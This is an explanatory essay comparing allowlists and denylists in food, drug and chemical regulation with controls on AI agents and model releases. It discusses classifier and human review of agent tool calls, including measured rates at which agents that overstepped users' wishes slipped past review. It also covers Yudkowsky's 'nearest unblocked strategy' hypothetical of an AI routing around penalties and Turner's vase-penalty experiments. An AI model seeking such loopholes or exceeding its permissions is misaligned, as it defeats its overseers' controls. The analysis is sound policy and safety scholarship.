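# Allowlists and Denylists for Controlling AI: Evidence from Food, Drug, Chemical and Trade Regulation

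## What allowlists and denylists are, and what they control in AI

Under an allowlist, people may do, sell or run only what is listed, while a denylist allows everything except what is listed. Governments use both to regulate food, medicines, chemicals and trade, and computer administrators use both to decide which programs may run on a machine. Developers and governments now face the same choice when they decide what an AI system may do, for whom, and whether a company may release it at all. An allowlist gives control over things nobody thought of in advance, but it also blocks many harmless things, and it is hard to know when the added control justifies that.

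### The item nobody listed

The glossary entry *allowlist* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision". NIST's definition of a blocklist, its word for a denylist, is the same except that "blocked" replaces "allowed". (The older names were whitelist and blacklist.) In practice, the two differ in their default, the rule for an item that no list mentions, which is either to forbid it (default-deny) or to permit it (default-allow).

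Two of NIST's security controls for software are nearly identical except for their default rule. Both require an organisation to list programs and keep the list up to date. One, which The Aerospace Corporation reprints, prescribes an "allow-all, deny-by-exception" policy, while the other, in myctrl.tools' *Authorized Software — Allow-By-Exception*, prescribes "deny-all, permit-by-exception".

Lawyers call an allowlist a positive list and a denylist a negative list, terms that are easy to mix up. *Establishment of internationally consistent sanitation regulations for food apparatus, containers and packaging*, from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, defines both terms and explains a plan to move plastics from a negative list to a positive one. By the ministry's count at the time, the United States, the EU, China and India had positive lists for food packaging, while Canada, Russia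 and Japan had negative ones. Rich countries with competent regulators had chosen different approaches for the same products.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008* (2008) lets companies sell only the food additives on its list, and it bars any food that contains an unlisted one. If a company invents a sweetener, using it in food is illegal from the start, and nobody has to show that it is harmful. To get it listed, the company must apply, and the sweetener must raise no safety concern at the proposed level of use, meet a technological need that other practicable means cannot meet, and not mislead consumers. Even a safe sweetener stays off the list if it meets no such need. The sweetener must also serve one of the purposes the law sets for sweeteners, such as replacing sugar in a lower-calorie food.

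If the application succeeds, the sweetener gets an entry with a name and an E number. The entry covers only the substance that the regulators assessed. If the company switches from extracting the sweetener from a plant to making it with a microbe, the law can treat the result as a different additive, which needs a new entry or a new specification before anyone may sell it.

Under a denylist, the same sweetener can go on sale at once and stay on sale until the authorities have grounds to add it to the list. Japan's old packaging rules worked this way, and the ministry said it could not immediately restrict even a substance that other countries had banned, because it first had to set a standard for it.

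The same problem arises many times an hour with an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Each request to use a tool is a tool call. Suppose a developer gives Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a new tool that posts messages to the office chat, and no rule in the settings mentions it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the setting that determines what happens when Claude Code calls the tool. The software refuses the call in `dontAsk` mode (default-deny) and runs it in `bypassPermissions` mode (default-allow), so a developer can switch from one default to the other by changing one word.

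### Sending it to a reviewer

Claude Code has other modes that send an unlisted call to a reviewer for a decision on that one case, instead of automatically permitting or refusing it. This third outcome is "ask." In Manual mode, the software stops and asks a person to decide. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions, a second AI model called a classifier decides. The reviewer can also be ordinary code. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a hook that developers can use to handle calls their rules don't cover.

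Regulators also use "ask", but their decisions take longer. An agent's call usually waits for seconds, while the European sweetener stays off the market for as long as the European Food Safety Authority is studying it. For the maker, "ask" therefore works as a ban until the sweetener is approved. Without a way to request additions, an allowlist could not change after it was written, so one NIST glossary definition pairs default-deny with "a clear, concise, timely process for adding exceptions".

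"Ask" leaves the decision to a reviewer, so the outcome depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. The evidence suggests that people review AI agents' actions poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those commands were probably safe. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

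These people were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Someone guarding a live customer database would presumably check more carefully. The same users can also say no. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code shows them for approval. The stream of small, mostly harmless requests seems to wear people down. For those requests, "ask" comes close to default-allow when the person answering is tired.

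### Wrongful blocks and wrongful passes

A wrongful block forbids something that would have been harmless and useful, and a wrongful pass permits something that turns out to be harmful. The default determines which of these mistakes is possible for an unlisted item. Under default-deny, every unlisted item is blocked, so the only possible mistakes are wrongful blocks, while default-allow permits all unlisted items, so the only possible mistakes are wrongful passes.

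For items on a list, the errors are reversed. Putting a harmful additive on an allowlist is a wrongful pass, and putting a harmless one on a denylist is a wrongful block. Default-deny therefore protects people only to the extent that someone has checked the allowlist's entries carefully.

A reviewer can make both mistakes, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* measures both for an early version of the classifier. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, it let 17% through. The classifier works in two stages, and the first stage alone, which has instructions to lean towards blocking, had rates of 8.5% and 6.6%. Adding the second, more careful stage removed nearly all the wrongful blocks and more than doubled the wrongful passes. (With only 52 cases the 17%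 is loose. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 29%.)

Some arithmetic shows how lopsided the plain defaults are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 unlisted tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. The 10 is invented, but the classifier's rates are measured.

| Rule for unlisted calls | Wrongful blocks, out of 990 harmless calls | Wrongful passes, out of 10 harmful calls |
|---|---|---|
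| Deny all | 990 | 0 |
| Allow all | 0 | 10 |
| Ask the classifier's first stage only | about 84 | about 0.7 |
| Ask the full classifier | about 4 | about 1.7 |

Nobody would run a coding agent on the first row, because it would do hardly any work. The last row might still allow far too much for an agent with access to a power station. The choice depends on how bad each kind of error would be. It also depends on whether a decent reviewer exists, and no reviewer can give an answer on a new sweetener or a new AI model in seconds.

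### Four things a list can cover

In AI, people use the word "allowlist" for quite different things, and they often misunderstand each other when arguing about it because one person is talking about an agent's commands and another about a whole model.

A list can cover an agent's actions. For example, a developer can set Claude Code to run a project's tests and read its files during automated checks, and to refuse nearly everything else. A list can also cover a model's capabilities, or the topics it will help with. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A list can cover users, too. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access, meaning to people or organisations it has approved, according to its *Made with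 Fable 5.1*. Finally, a list can cover the release of the model itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, but at first it deployed Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers that involves the US government.

These choices interact, because a company that knows who is asking can use a shorter denylist of questions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are also one model with two sets of safeguards. The public version is open to anyone but has tighter limits on topics. Only approved users can use the restricted version, and its safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

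The four also differ in how hard they are to list. A company can keep a register of approved users, and a developer can list the dozen commands a test script needs. Nobody can list every harmless question people might ask a general-purpose model, which is a large part of why limits on topics tend to be denylists.

### Lists inside lists

Hardly any real regime is purely an allowlist or purely a denylist. An entry on the EU's additive list also states which foods the additive may go into and under what conditions, often including a maximum level. A sweetener listed only for soft drinks is forbidden in bread, and in soft drinks above the permitted dose. Additives are forbidden in baby food by default, unless the list specifically provides for them. The law's definition of a food additive excludes gelatin and inulin (a plant fibre), so this allowlist does not cover them.

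Agents' permissions nest in the same way. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a developer who lets Claude Code commit changes with the program git but has it refuse commands that begin with `git push`, which would send those changes to a shared server. Git is on the allowlist, but one of its arguments is forbidden. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, describes a much looser setup on the instructor's own laptop, where one entry approves every shell command and about twenty deny rules block well-known destructive commands, such as wiping a disk. Although the shell is formally on an allowlist, this is effectively default-allow with a short denylist. The instructor justifies it by saying that everything important is already backed up elsewhere, but the slides warn students not to start with this setup because the deny rules "cannot block what [they do]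 not match".

A single entry can sometimes change the default for everything not listed. In Claude Code, the `/cd` command moves a session to another folder. It normally prompts the user about an unfamiliar folder, but once `/cd` has even one allow rule, it rejects every folder that no allow rule covers.

US food law has a denylist, but it sits inside a default-deny regime, so a reader who looks only at the list can badly misjudge what is legal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substances Prohibited from Use in Human Food* (2013) includes dulcin, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Dulcin* (2005) describes as a synthetic chemical about 250 times as sweet as sucrose. A new sweetener's absence from the list does not make it legal to sell. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides the list only "for easy reference purposes", and the opening section adds that no substance may go into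 food unless it meets all the requirements of the underlying act. FindLaw showed the same rule as current in January 2025. Since 1958, that act has required manufacturers to get the FDA's approval for food additives before sale, as *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) explains.

So it is more useful to ask which default applies at each level of a regime than whether the whole regime is an allowlist. In food regulation, the levels are the substance, the food and the dose. In AI, they are the model, the user, the topic and the tool call.

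List-writers can also avoid going through items one at a time. A class rule covers a whole family of items that share a property. The US list, for example, bars cyclamate "and its derivatives", though its ban on dulcin covers only dulcin itself. Grandfathering puts items already in use onto an allowlist without reviewing them. The EU partly did this in 2008, when it provided for existing additives to move onto its new list after a review that excluded any new risk assessment. An exemption takes items out of the regime altogether. The US Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, with salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar in mind. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway*, an article on US food safety review, counts this among the exceptions that have since grown large enough to defeat the rule.

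## The case for forbidding by default

Any allowlist or denylist will leave something out. The case for default-deny starts from the very different ways people discover gaps in the two kinds of list.

### Who notices the mistake

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is about how to keep the users of a shared computer out of one another's files. One of its eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". In a passage reprinted in Shostack + Friends' *Friday Star Wars* (2005), Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

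If an administrator forgets an entry on an allowlist, someone who should have access is locked out and complains, and the administrator fixes the mistake, probably the same day. Forgetting an entry on a denylist lets in someone who should not have access, and nobody complains. Ordinary users don't try to open files that aren't theirs, so normal use never reveals the gap, and the first person to find it may be an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the designers of a large system will always think too little about some of its objects. Access to those objects then depends on the default.

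Saltzer and Schroeder also called default-allow the "wrong psychological base" for a secure design. It requires a designer to have a reason to refuse access, whereas default-deny requires a reason to grant it. A designer who hasn't thought hard about an object will have neither reason ready, so the default will apply.

This argument holds only if people know what they are missing when they are refused. An employee locked out of a file knows, but a patient who would have benefited from a drug that never reached the market usually doesn't, so in medicine it can be the wrongful block that goes unnoticed. The argument therefore fits an AI agent's tool calls, where the developer sees refusals on screen, much better than it fits the approval of whole products.

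### 75,000 viruses and 30 programs

Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the early firewalls, made a blunter case thirty years later. Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) ranks "default permit" first and "enumerating badness", his name for keeping a denylist, second. A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new pieces of malicious code appeared each month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his machine. The antivirus company's list was 2,500 times as long as the one he would have needed, and each month it grew by more entries than his whole list contained. The company also could not list a new worm until somebody had caught it, so its list was always out of date.

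Ranum had tried allowlists in his own work. A client with a banking website wanted equipment that would recognise known attacks and divert them. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed address on the site instead and divert everything else to a locked-down server. He reports that the site held up well for years. In 1994 he also wrote software to alert administrators to trouble in a firewall's logs. The first version searched for entries he knew to be bad, but the second discarded entries he knew to be boring and showed the rest, which revealed problems he would never have thought to look for.

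IT executives told him their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use. He answered that a chief technology officer who doesn't know what the technology is doing can't plan for capacity or disasters either. That may be a fair criticism of the executives, but it doesn't make their lists any easier to write. One expert's own computer is about the easiest case for such a list. Daniel Miessler, another security writer, thought allowing only what is good was "a great idea", but had "major issues" with the essay and titled his reply *Markus Ranum an Idealist to a Fault*.

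### The next-best plan

Virus writers deliberately look for gaps in a denylist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), argued that an AI could find such gaps without hostile intent, just by being good at its task.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the alignment wiki Arbital, illustrates this with a story. Programmers build an AI to make people happy, and at first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it gets more capable, it finds that giving people heroin scores better. The programmers catch this in time and subtract 100 points from any plan that uses heroin. The best remaining plan uses cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and the AI tries to invent a new one, as human chemists already do to get round drug laws. They penalise the AI for drugging people at all, so it plans to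 build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily.

At round *i*, the AI picks the plan *X*ᵢ with the highest score *U*ᵢ. The programmers dislike *X*ᵢ and subtract a penalty *P*ᵢ, so the new score is *U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ. The penalty doesn't change what made *X*ᵢ score well, so the AI's next choice tends to be a similar plan that scores well for the same reason but falls just outside the definition of *P*ᵢ. After each patch, the AI may behave well until it can think of more plans.

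The argument applies only when an AI searches for whatever scores best, the setting has too many possible plans for anyone to check, and nobody can specify the goal exactly. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on playing the centre square works because people can check every other square and see that none serves the same purpose. Chess has too many possible plans to check, but winning is exactly defined, so programmers don't have to keep correcting what the program counts as a good move. For richer settings, Yudkowsky wanted AIs to work only within "conservative categories containing actively whitelisted strategies".

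In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with nearly all of this but drew a different conclusion. He thought "maximise this, except for these bad cases" was so hopeless that reasonable people wouldn't build it, so the problem counted against that design and not against AI in general. Yudkowsky suspected that any advanced AI would end up maximising something over a huge range of plans. Today's agents don't use a hand-written score with penalties subtracted, but developers do reward them in training for finishing tasks. The argument therefore applies to the extent that these agents look for another route when something blocks the first.

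### Learning a narrow rule

Nobody can write out every acceptable plan for a capable AI, so it has to generalise from approved examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, also by Yudkowsky, discusses how far it should generalise. Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too, and adds only 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17. "Primes from 3 to 19" adds only 7, 11 and 17. A list of just the four approved numbers adds nothing, so it can't be used to approve anything new.

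Yudkowsky wanted a rule that is simple but lets in as little as possible. His example is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns from good and bad burritos and picks the simplest rule that separates them, the designers have to think of every way a burrito can be unsafe. A bad example containing botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin, and adding ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Under a narrow rule, the designers show it good burritos, none of which contain poison, and it makes only burritos similar to those. The AI should also prefer buying ingredients and cooking them to building the burrito with nanomachines, and if only nanomachines will work, it should flag that step for a person to check. This is the "ask" outcome again, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it has the usual problems of relying on users to check.

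A commenter wrote the idea as a formula for the AI to minimise in training, with λ setting how much simplicity matters:

(1 − λ) × (100 × wrongful passes + wrongful blocks) + λ × complexity

The factor of 100 makes one wrongful pass as bad as a hundred wrongful blocks. Yudkowsky had already resisted this sort of summary, because the training examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. If the examples don't include a poisoned burrito, a rule that lets poison through makes no mistakes in training, so the 100-fold penalty never applies. He was also unsure that narrow rules would hold against a powerful optimiser, since even a narrow category may contain a few dangerous items, and a strong enough search would find them.

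### Turner's vases

In 2018 the alignment researcher Alex Turner implemented the general idea. *Worrying about the Vase*, which he wrote as TurnTrout, takes up a standard problem in which a robot has to carry a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving the box will probably knock the vase over. Listing everything the robot mustn't break would take too long, so Turner listed the kinds of change it may cause and penalised the rest.

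The robot keeps a set of probabilities for what each object is. Say it is 95% sure that the thing in its path is a vase and gives 5% to a heap of shards. After it walks straight through, those figures swap, so 0.9 of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards". If "vase to shards" is not on the list, the robot pays a penalty in proportion to that 0.9. Now suppose it earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step, and the penalty is 5 times the shift. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out Turner's correction for noisy sensors.)

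| Route | Steps | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Around the vase | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The robot goes around the vase. Nobody had to tell it about vases specifically, and it would protect a lamp or a cat in the same way. But with a multiplier of 2, the penalty falls to 1.8, the straight route scores 4.2, and the robot breaks the vase. This allowlist therefore penalizes unlisted changes without forbidding them outright. Turner counted this as an advantage because the robot can still act when no perfect option exists.

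A supervisor extends the list by showing the robot videos of acceptable changes. Each entry permits a change in only one direction, so allowing the robot to mend a vase does not allow it to break one. Turner also sketched a version without named categories, in which the robot represents objects as points in a learned space and is penalized according to how far a change is from the nearest approved one.

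He tested the first version in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with the list finished every level without a side effect when sensor noise was at reasonable levels. This shows that the mechanism works when somebody has already divided the world into the right objects. Outside a grid, making that division is much of the difficulty.

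Turner wrote that an incomplete list would mean "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior", but the problems he lists include exceptions. A robot that passes a strong magnet over a hard drive is not penalized, because the drive still counts as a drive. A robot that comes to see a tiled floor as many separate tiles may no longer count pulling them up as a change. In both cases, the harm would get through even a perfect list because the categories don't cover it, much as gelatin falls outside the EU's additive list.

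He worried most about what he called clinginess. The penalty applies to changes in the world no matter who causes them, so the robot has a reason to stop people from breaking their own vases. The easiest way to avoid penalties might be to put everything in protective storage. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought this was the most damning flaw, because adding a safeguard to a well-behaved AI shouldn't make it behave badly. He also pointed out a problem with timing. If the penalty covers only immediate effects, the robot isn't penalized when every vase falls over after it has finished. If the penalty covers long-term effects, an AI might cure a patient and then kill them, because a living patient would go on to cause many unlisted changes.

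### Making the developer prove it

Approval regulation applies default-deny to whole products, and its supporters care most about who has to produce the evidence of safety. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, opens with the S.E. Massengill Company, which in 1937 began selling a liquid form of a drug for strep throat. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

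AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. Of the arguments for requiring approval, I think this one applies best to AI.

Requiring evidence before sale gives a company a financial reason to find out whether its product is harmful, whereas a company that may sell until somebody proves harm loses nothing by not knowing and may lose a great deal by finding out. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* also points out that large technology companies can budget for fines, and that enforcement often comes too late to repair the harm. AI Now supports the approach with reservations, warning that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture the regulator.

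Under Salvador's plan, a developer would need a regulator's permission even to train a model using more than some large amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the model's requirements, and the developer would propose an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would state the conditions for its release. Salvador argues that the process is manageable because so few models would cross the threshold.

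The plan copies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. Salvador cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two planes of that model crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A further difficulty for AI, which Salvador acknowledges, is that nobody knows how to write a comprehensive list of requirements. Such a list names the dangers that a developer must rule out, so it is in effect a denylist inside a default-deny regime. A model with a danger that nobody thought of could pass every test. Ranum's banking site blocked attacks he had never imagined, but requiring approval for AI models wouldn't block unforeseen dangers unless the reviewers could look beyond their own list.

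Some of the companies that would have to comply also want binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which he runs, had earlier backed only transparency laws because the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too vague, and rules written then might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He argued that frontier models should go through testing like aircraft and that "their release should be blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards.

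The detailed proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is milder than that sounds. It covers only large developers and four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under one of several options it offers lawmakers, an agency could fine a developer or prohibit its further releases after particular violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluation that finds a significant risk of catastrophe. Optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, or make it go to court first. A model with no violations could go on sale without prior approval. This is default-allow with a veto, because the government has to make the case against release, even though the developer has to produce the evidence.

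That difference matters for the most common complaint, which is about delay. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices, and predicted "long queues" of models waiting for approval (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Fortune, 2026). Salvador's plan could well produce such queues, but Anthropic's options need not, because developers could release models without waiting for approval. Amodei has the same worry about medicine, where he expects AI to overload a drug-approval process that already takes seven to eight years.

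### Is it easier to say what is safe?

All these arguments seem to assume that safe things are either fewer than harmful ones or easier to describe. The second assumption can't be literally true, because putting "not" in front of an exact description of everything safe gives an exact description of everything harmful. Neither description can therefore be much harder to write than the other.

However, an allowlist can leave out nearly everything that is safe and still protect people, as long as everything on it is safe. A denylist protects people only if it covers everything harmful. Ranum's 30 programs were a tiny fraction of the world's harmless software, but that didn't bother him because they were the ones he used. So default-deny requires only a group of safe things that is easy to describe and large enough for the job.

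A banking website meets that condition because the bank decides which addresses exist. An agent that runs the same tests every night also meets it. The condition fails when nobody can say in advance what the job will require. A commenter on Turner's post gave the examples of telling an AI to "make money" or "win this war". Either task changes the world in many ways. Sorting the acceptable changes from the rest takes a detailed understanding of what the user values, and an AI with that understanding would hardly need the list. The condition fails in much the same way for a general-purpose model that answers questions from anyone.

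An allowlist also fails when its entries are too broad. A web browser is one program on Ranum's list, but it runs code from every site he visits. Entries that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records using only listed calls.

Sometimes the harmful items are easier to list than the harmless ones. Banks block stolen cards by number and leave all others working. Owners usually report the loss quickly, and a thief can't get around the block by changing a digit.

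## The case for permitting by default

Supporters of default-allow want most new technology to be permitted unless it is specifically prohibited, as a bank lets a card work unless it is listed as stolen. Although nobody has a comparable list of harmful technologies, supporters argue that people learn a technology's uses and flaws mainly by using it, and that governments can deal with most problems as they appear.

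### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer wrote *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre. The book opens with what he calls "the permission question", whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and sell something new. He argues that new technologies and business models should be legal by default, and that anyone who wants to stop one in advance must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Under approval regulation, the burden of proof falls on the inventor instead.

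Thierer accepts that governments will sometimes need to act early, but says they should first weigh the costs against the benefits. He doesn't object to families and companies being as cautious as they like. If one household avoids a new gadget, its neighbours can still try it and everyone learns from the result, but a legal ban prevents this.

In 2023, when Congress was discussing licences for powerful AI systems, Thierer and Neil Chilson applied the argument to AI in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They pointed out that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers. It relies instead on the courts, consumer protection, competition and rules for particular uses, such as medical devices. They argued that a regulator for all of AI would have to judge its use in policing, transport,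 music and games, and would become "a miniature version of all of government". Supporters of licensing, including Markus Anderljung and colleagues in a passage that the AI Now Institute reprints, reply that governments already require licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The two sides disagree partly about whether a frontier model is more like a computer or a power station.

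The idea returned in May 2026, this time from a Republican White House. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which certain models would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Critics objected at once, and the order President Trump eventually signed made participation voluntary, as Newsday reported. The proposal still has prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who called for drug-style approval in October 2026, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

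### Uses nobody listed

Researchers can test a heart drug on people with heart disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, mentions uses such as reading scans, matching patients to clinical trials, detecting fraud and finding security flaws in software. Anyone who tried to list every permitted use would miss most of them.

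Older approval rules have already blocked uses that their writers did not foresee. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of federal standards for vehicle controls, which assume a human driver and so hinder self-driving cars. The FDA's approval process for medical devices assumes that a device stays the same after approval, which suits a hip joint better than diagnostic software that keeps learning. Carpenter (2024) takes drug-style approval for AI seriously, but lists the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons such approval could fit frontier models badly.

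However, a government can approve a model's release without listing its uses. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions, but American doctors may prescribe it for other conditions. Salvador's plan for frontier models lists dangers to rule out but does not list permitted uses. So this argument is much stronger against an allowlist of topics or uses than against a check before release.

A check before release takes time, and it delays every use at once. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model stays current. The drug figure includes laboratory work, so it greatly overstates the wait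 for the agency. The order Trump signed gave the government 30 days, or about 7 to 10% of the time such a model stays current. That is a real loss, but far smaller than the comparison with drugs suggests.

Supporters of default-allow also argue that users know their own needs better than any reviewer. In 2013 the FDA ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test. Some customers might have used that information to see a doctor earlier, and they were better placed than the agency to say whether they wanted it. But users can know what they need without knowing what a product contains. The people who took Massengill's medicine in 1937 knew they had sore throats, but they didn't know the medicine was poisonous. Users' judgement also doesn't protect bystanders, who never chose to take the risk.

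### The invisible graveyard

If a drug kills a patient, the official who approved it may have to explain the approval to Congress. Hardly anyone notices when a patient dies waiting for a good drug, so few people blame the agency. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore refuse and delay too much, even if they are honest and good at their jobs.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls the people who die because of delays in drug approval an "invisible graveyard". Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The article cites expert estimates that delays to this drug and related ones caused thousands of deaths a year.

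Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance makes a similar case in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as a decade earlier, although the number in testing had grown from around 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. Approvals could have failed to rise because the FDA was too timid, or because many of the drugs didn't work.

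People sometimes notice the losses from delay and complain. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA to demand experimental AIDS treatments. In AI, the companies that would lose from a delay are rich and have direct access to politicians. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off an earlier version of his AI order hours before the signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. A second Fortune report (2026) credited technology billionaires with persuading him. Some harms from approved products also go unnoticed, such as those from a chemical that slightly raises the cancer rate. An AI regulator would probably hear a lot from developers and very little from a patient whose diagnosis came late, so it could permit too much or too little.

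### Who can afford permission, and who grants it

Much of the cost of an application is the same for a large company as for a small one. If approval cost $5 million (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue, while a start-up that had raised $10 million would spend half its funding. Thierer and Chilson expected large AI companies to see this advantage and help write rules that raise their rivals' costs. They noted how friendly a Senate hearing was in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other witnesses at least partly supported ideas that included licences.

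Legislators can exempt small developers, as both Salvador's plan and Anthropic's framework do. A start-up that builds its product on another company's approved model might not need its own approval either. Liability also favours large companies, since they can easily absorb the cost of a lawsuit that could bankrupt a small one.

Castro's sharper worry is political. Castro argues that Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all the company's commercial releases. Officials could have done so just by delaying approval, without refusing it. Marchand adds that an agency might block AI that gives professional advice because it doesn't want to upset the boards that license human professionals. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power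 to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and threatens protected speech.

Castro and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* both compare approving a model to approving a book before publication, which American law almost never allows. The comparison may not persuade a court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

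Officials can also put pressure on companies without a licensing law. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes a framework that the administration hadn't published. Staff at the government's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A law with public criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would give officials less discretion than these informal arrangements do. The political argument is therefore mostly against vague powers, though Congress might not write a precise law.

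### Control after release

Under default-allow, governments still ban particular things. Thierer says they rightly restrict uranium and bazookas, for example. A narrow ban can also cover conduct. Fraud, for instance, is illegal whether someone commits it with a chatbot or a telephone. Thierer and Chilson point to agencies that can already recall unsafe cars, medical products and consumer goods. Castro wants Congress to pay for more government testing of frontier models and the owners of critical systems to fix the insecure software that attackers already exploit. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also proposes giving cyberdefenders early access to powerful models, which is in effect a small allowlist of users.

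These measures catch particular problems, but most of the everyday pressure to be careful has to come from liability, the duty to pay for harm. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when that pressure is enough. In the simplest model from Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, a company spends *x* on precautions, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *h*. The total cost to society is

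*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

If the company must pay for the harm, *h*, whenever an accident happens, its expected cost is the same as society's. By minimizing its own cost, it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone, and no official has to work out that level.

That version is strict liability, where the company pays even if it was careful. In most cases, courts apply negligence, where the company pays only if it took less care than it should have. In the model, both rules lead companies to take the right amount of care. But under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity. An AI developer under negligence might test its system properly and still release it too widely.

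Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or prior regulation works better. Liability does better when companies know more about the risk than officials do, when they can pay for the harm, and when victims are likely to sue. The fourth condition is administrative cost. Courts act only after something goes wrong, while regulators must also examine products that would never have hurt anyone. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

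The conditions point in different directions for a shop's faulty chatbot and for a model that helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.

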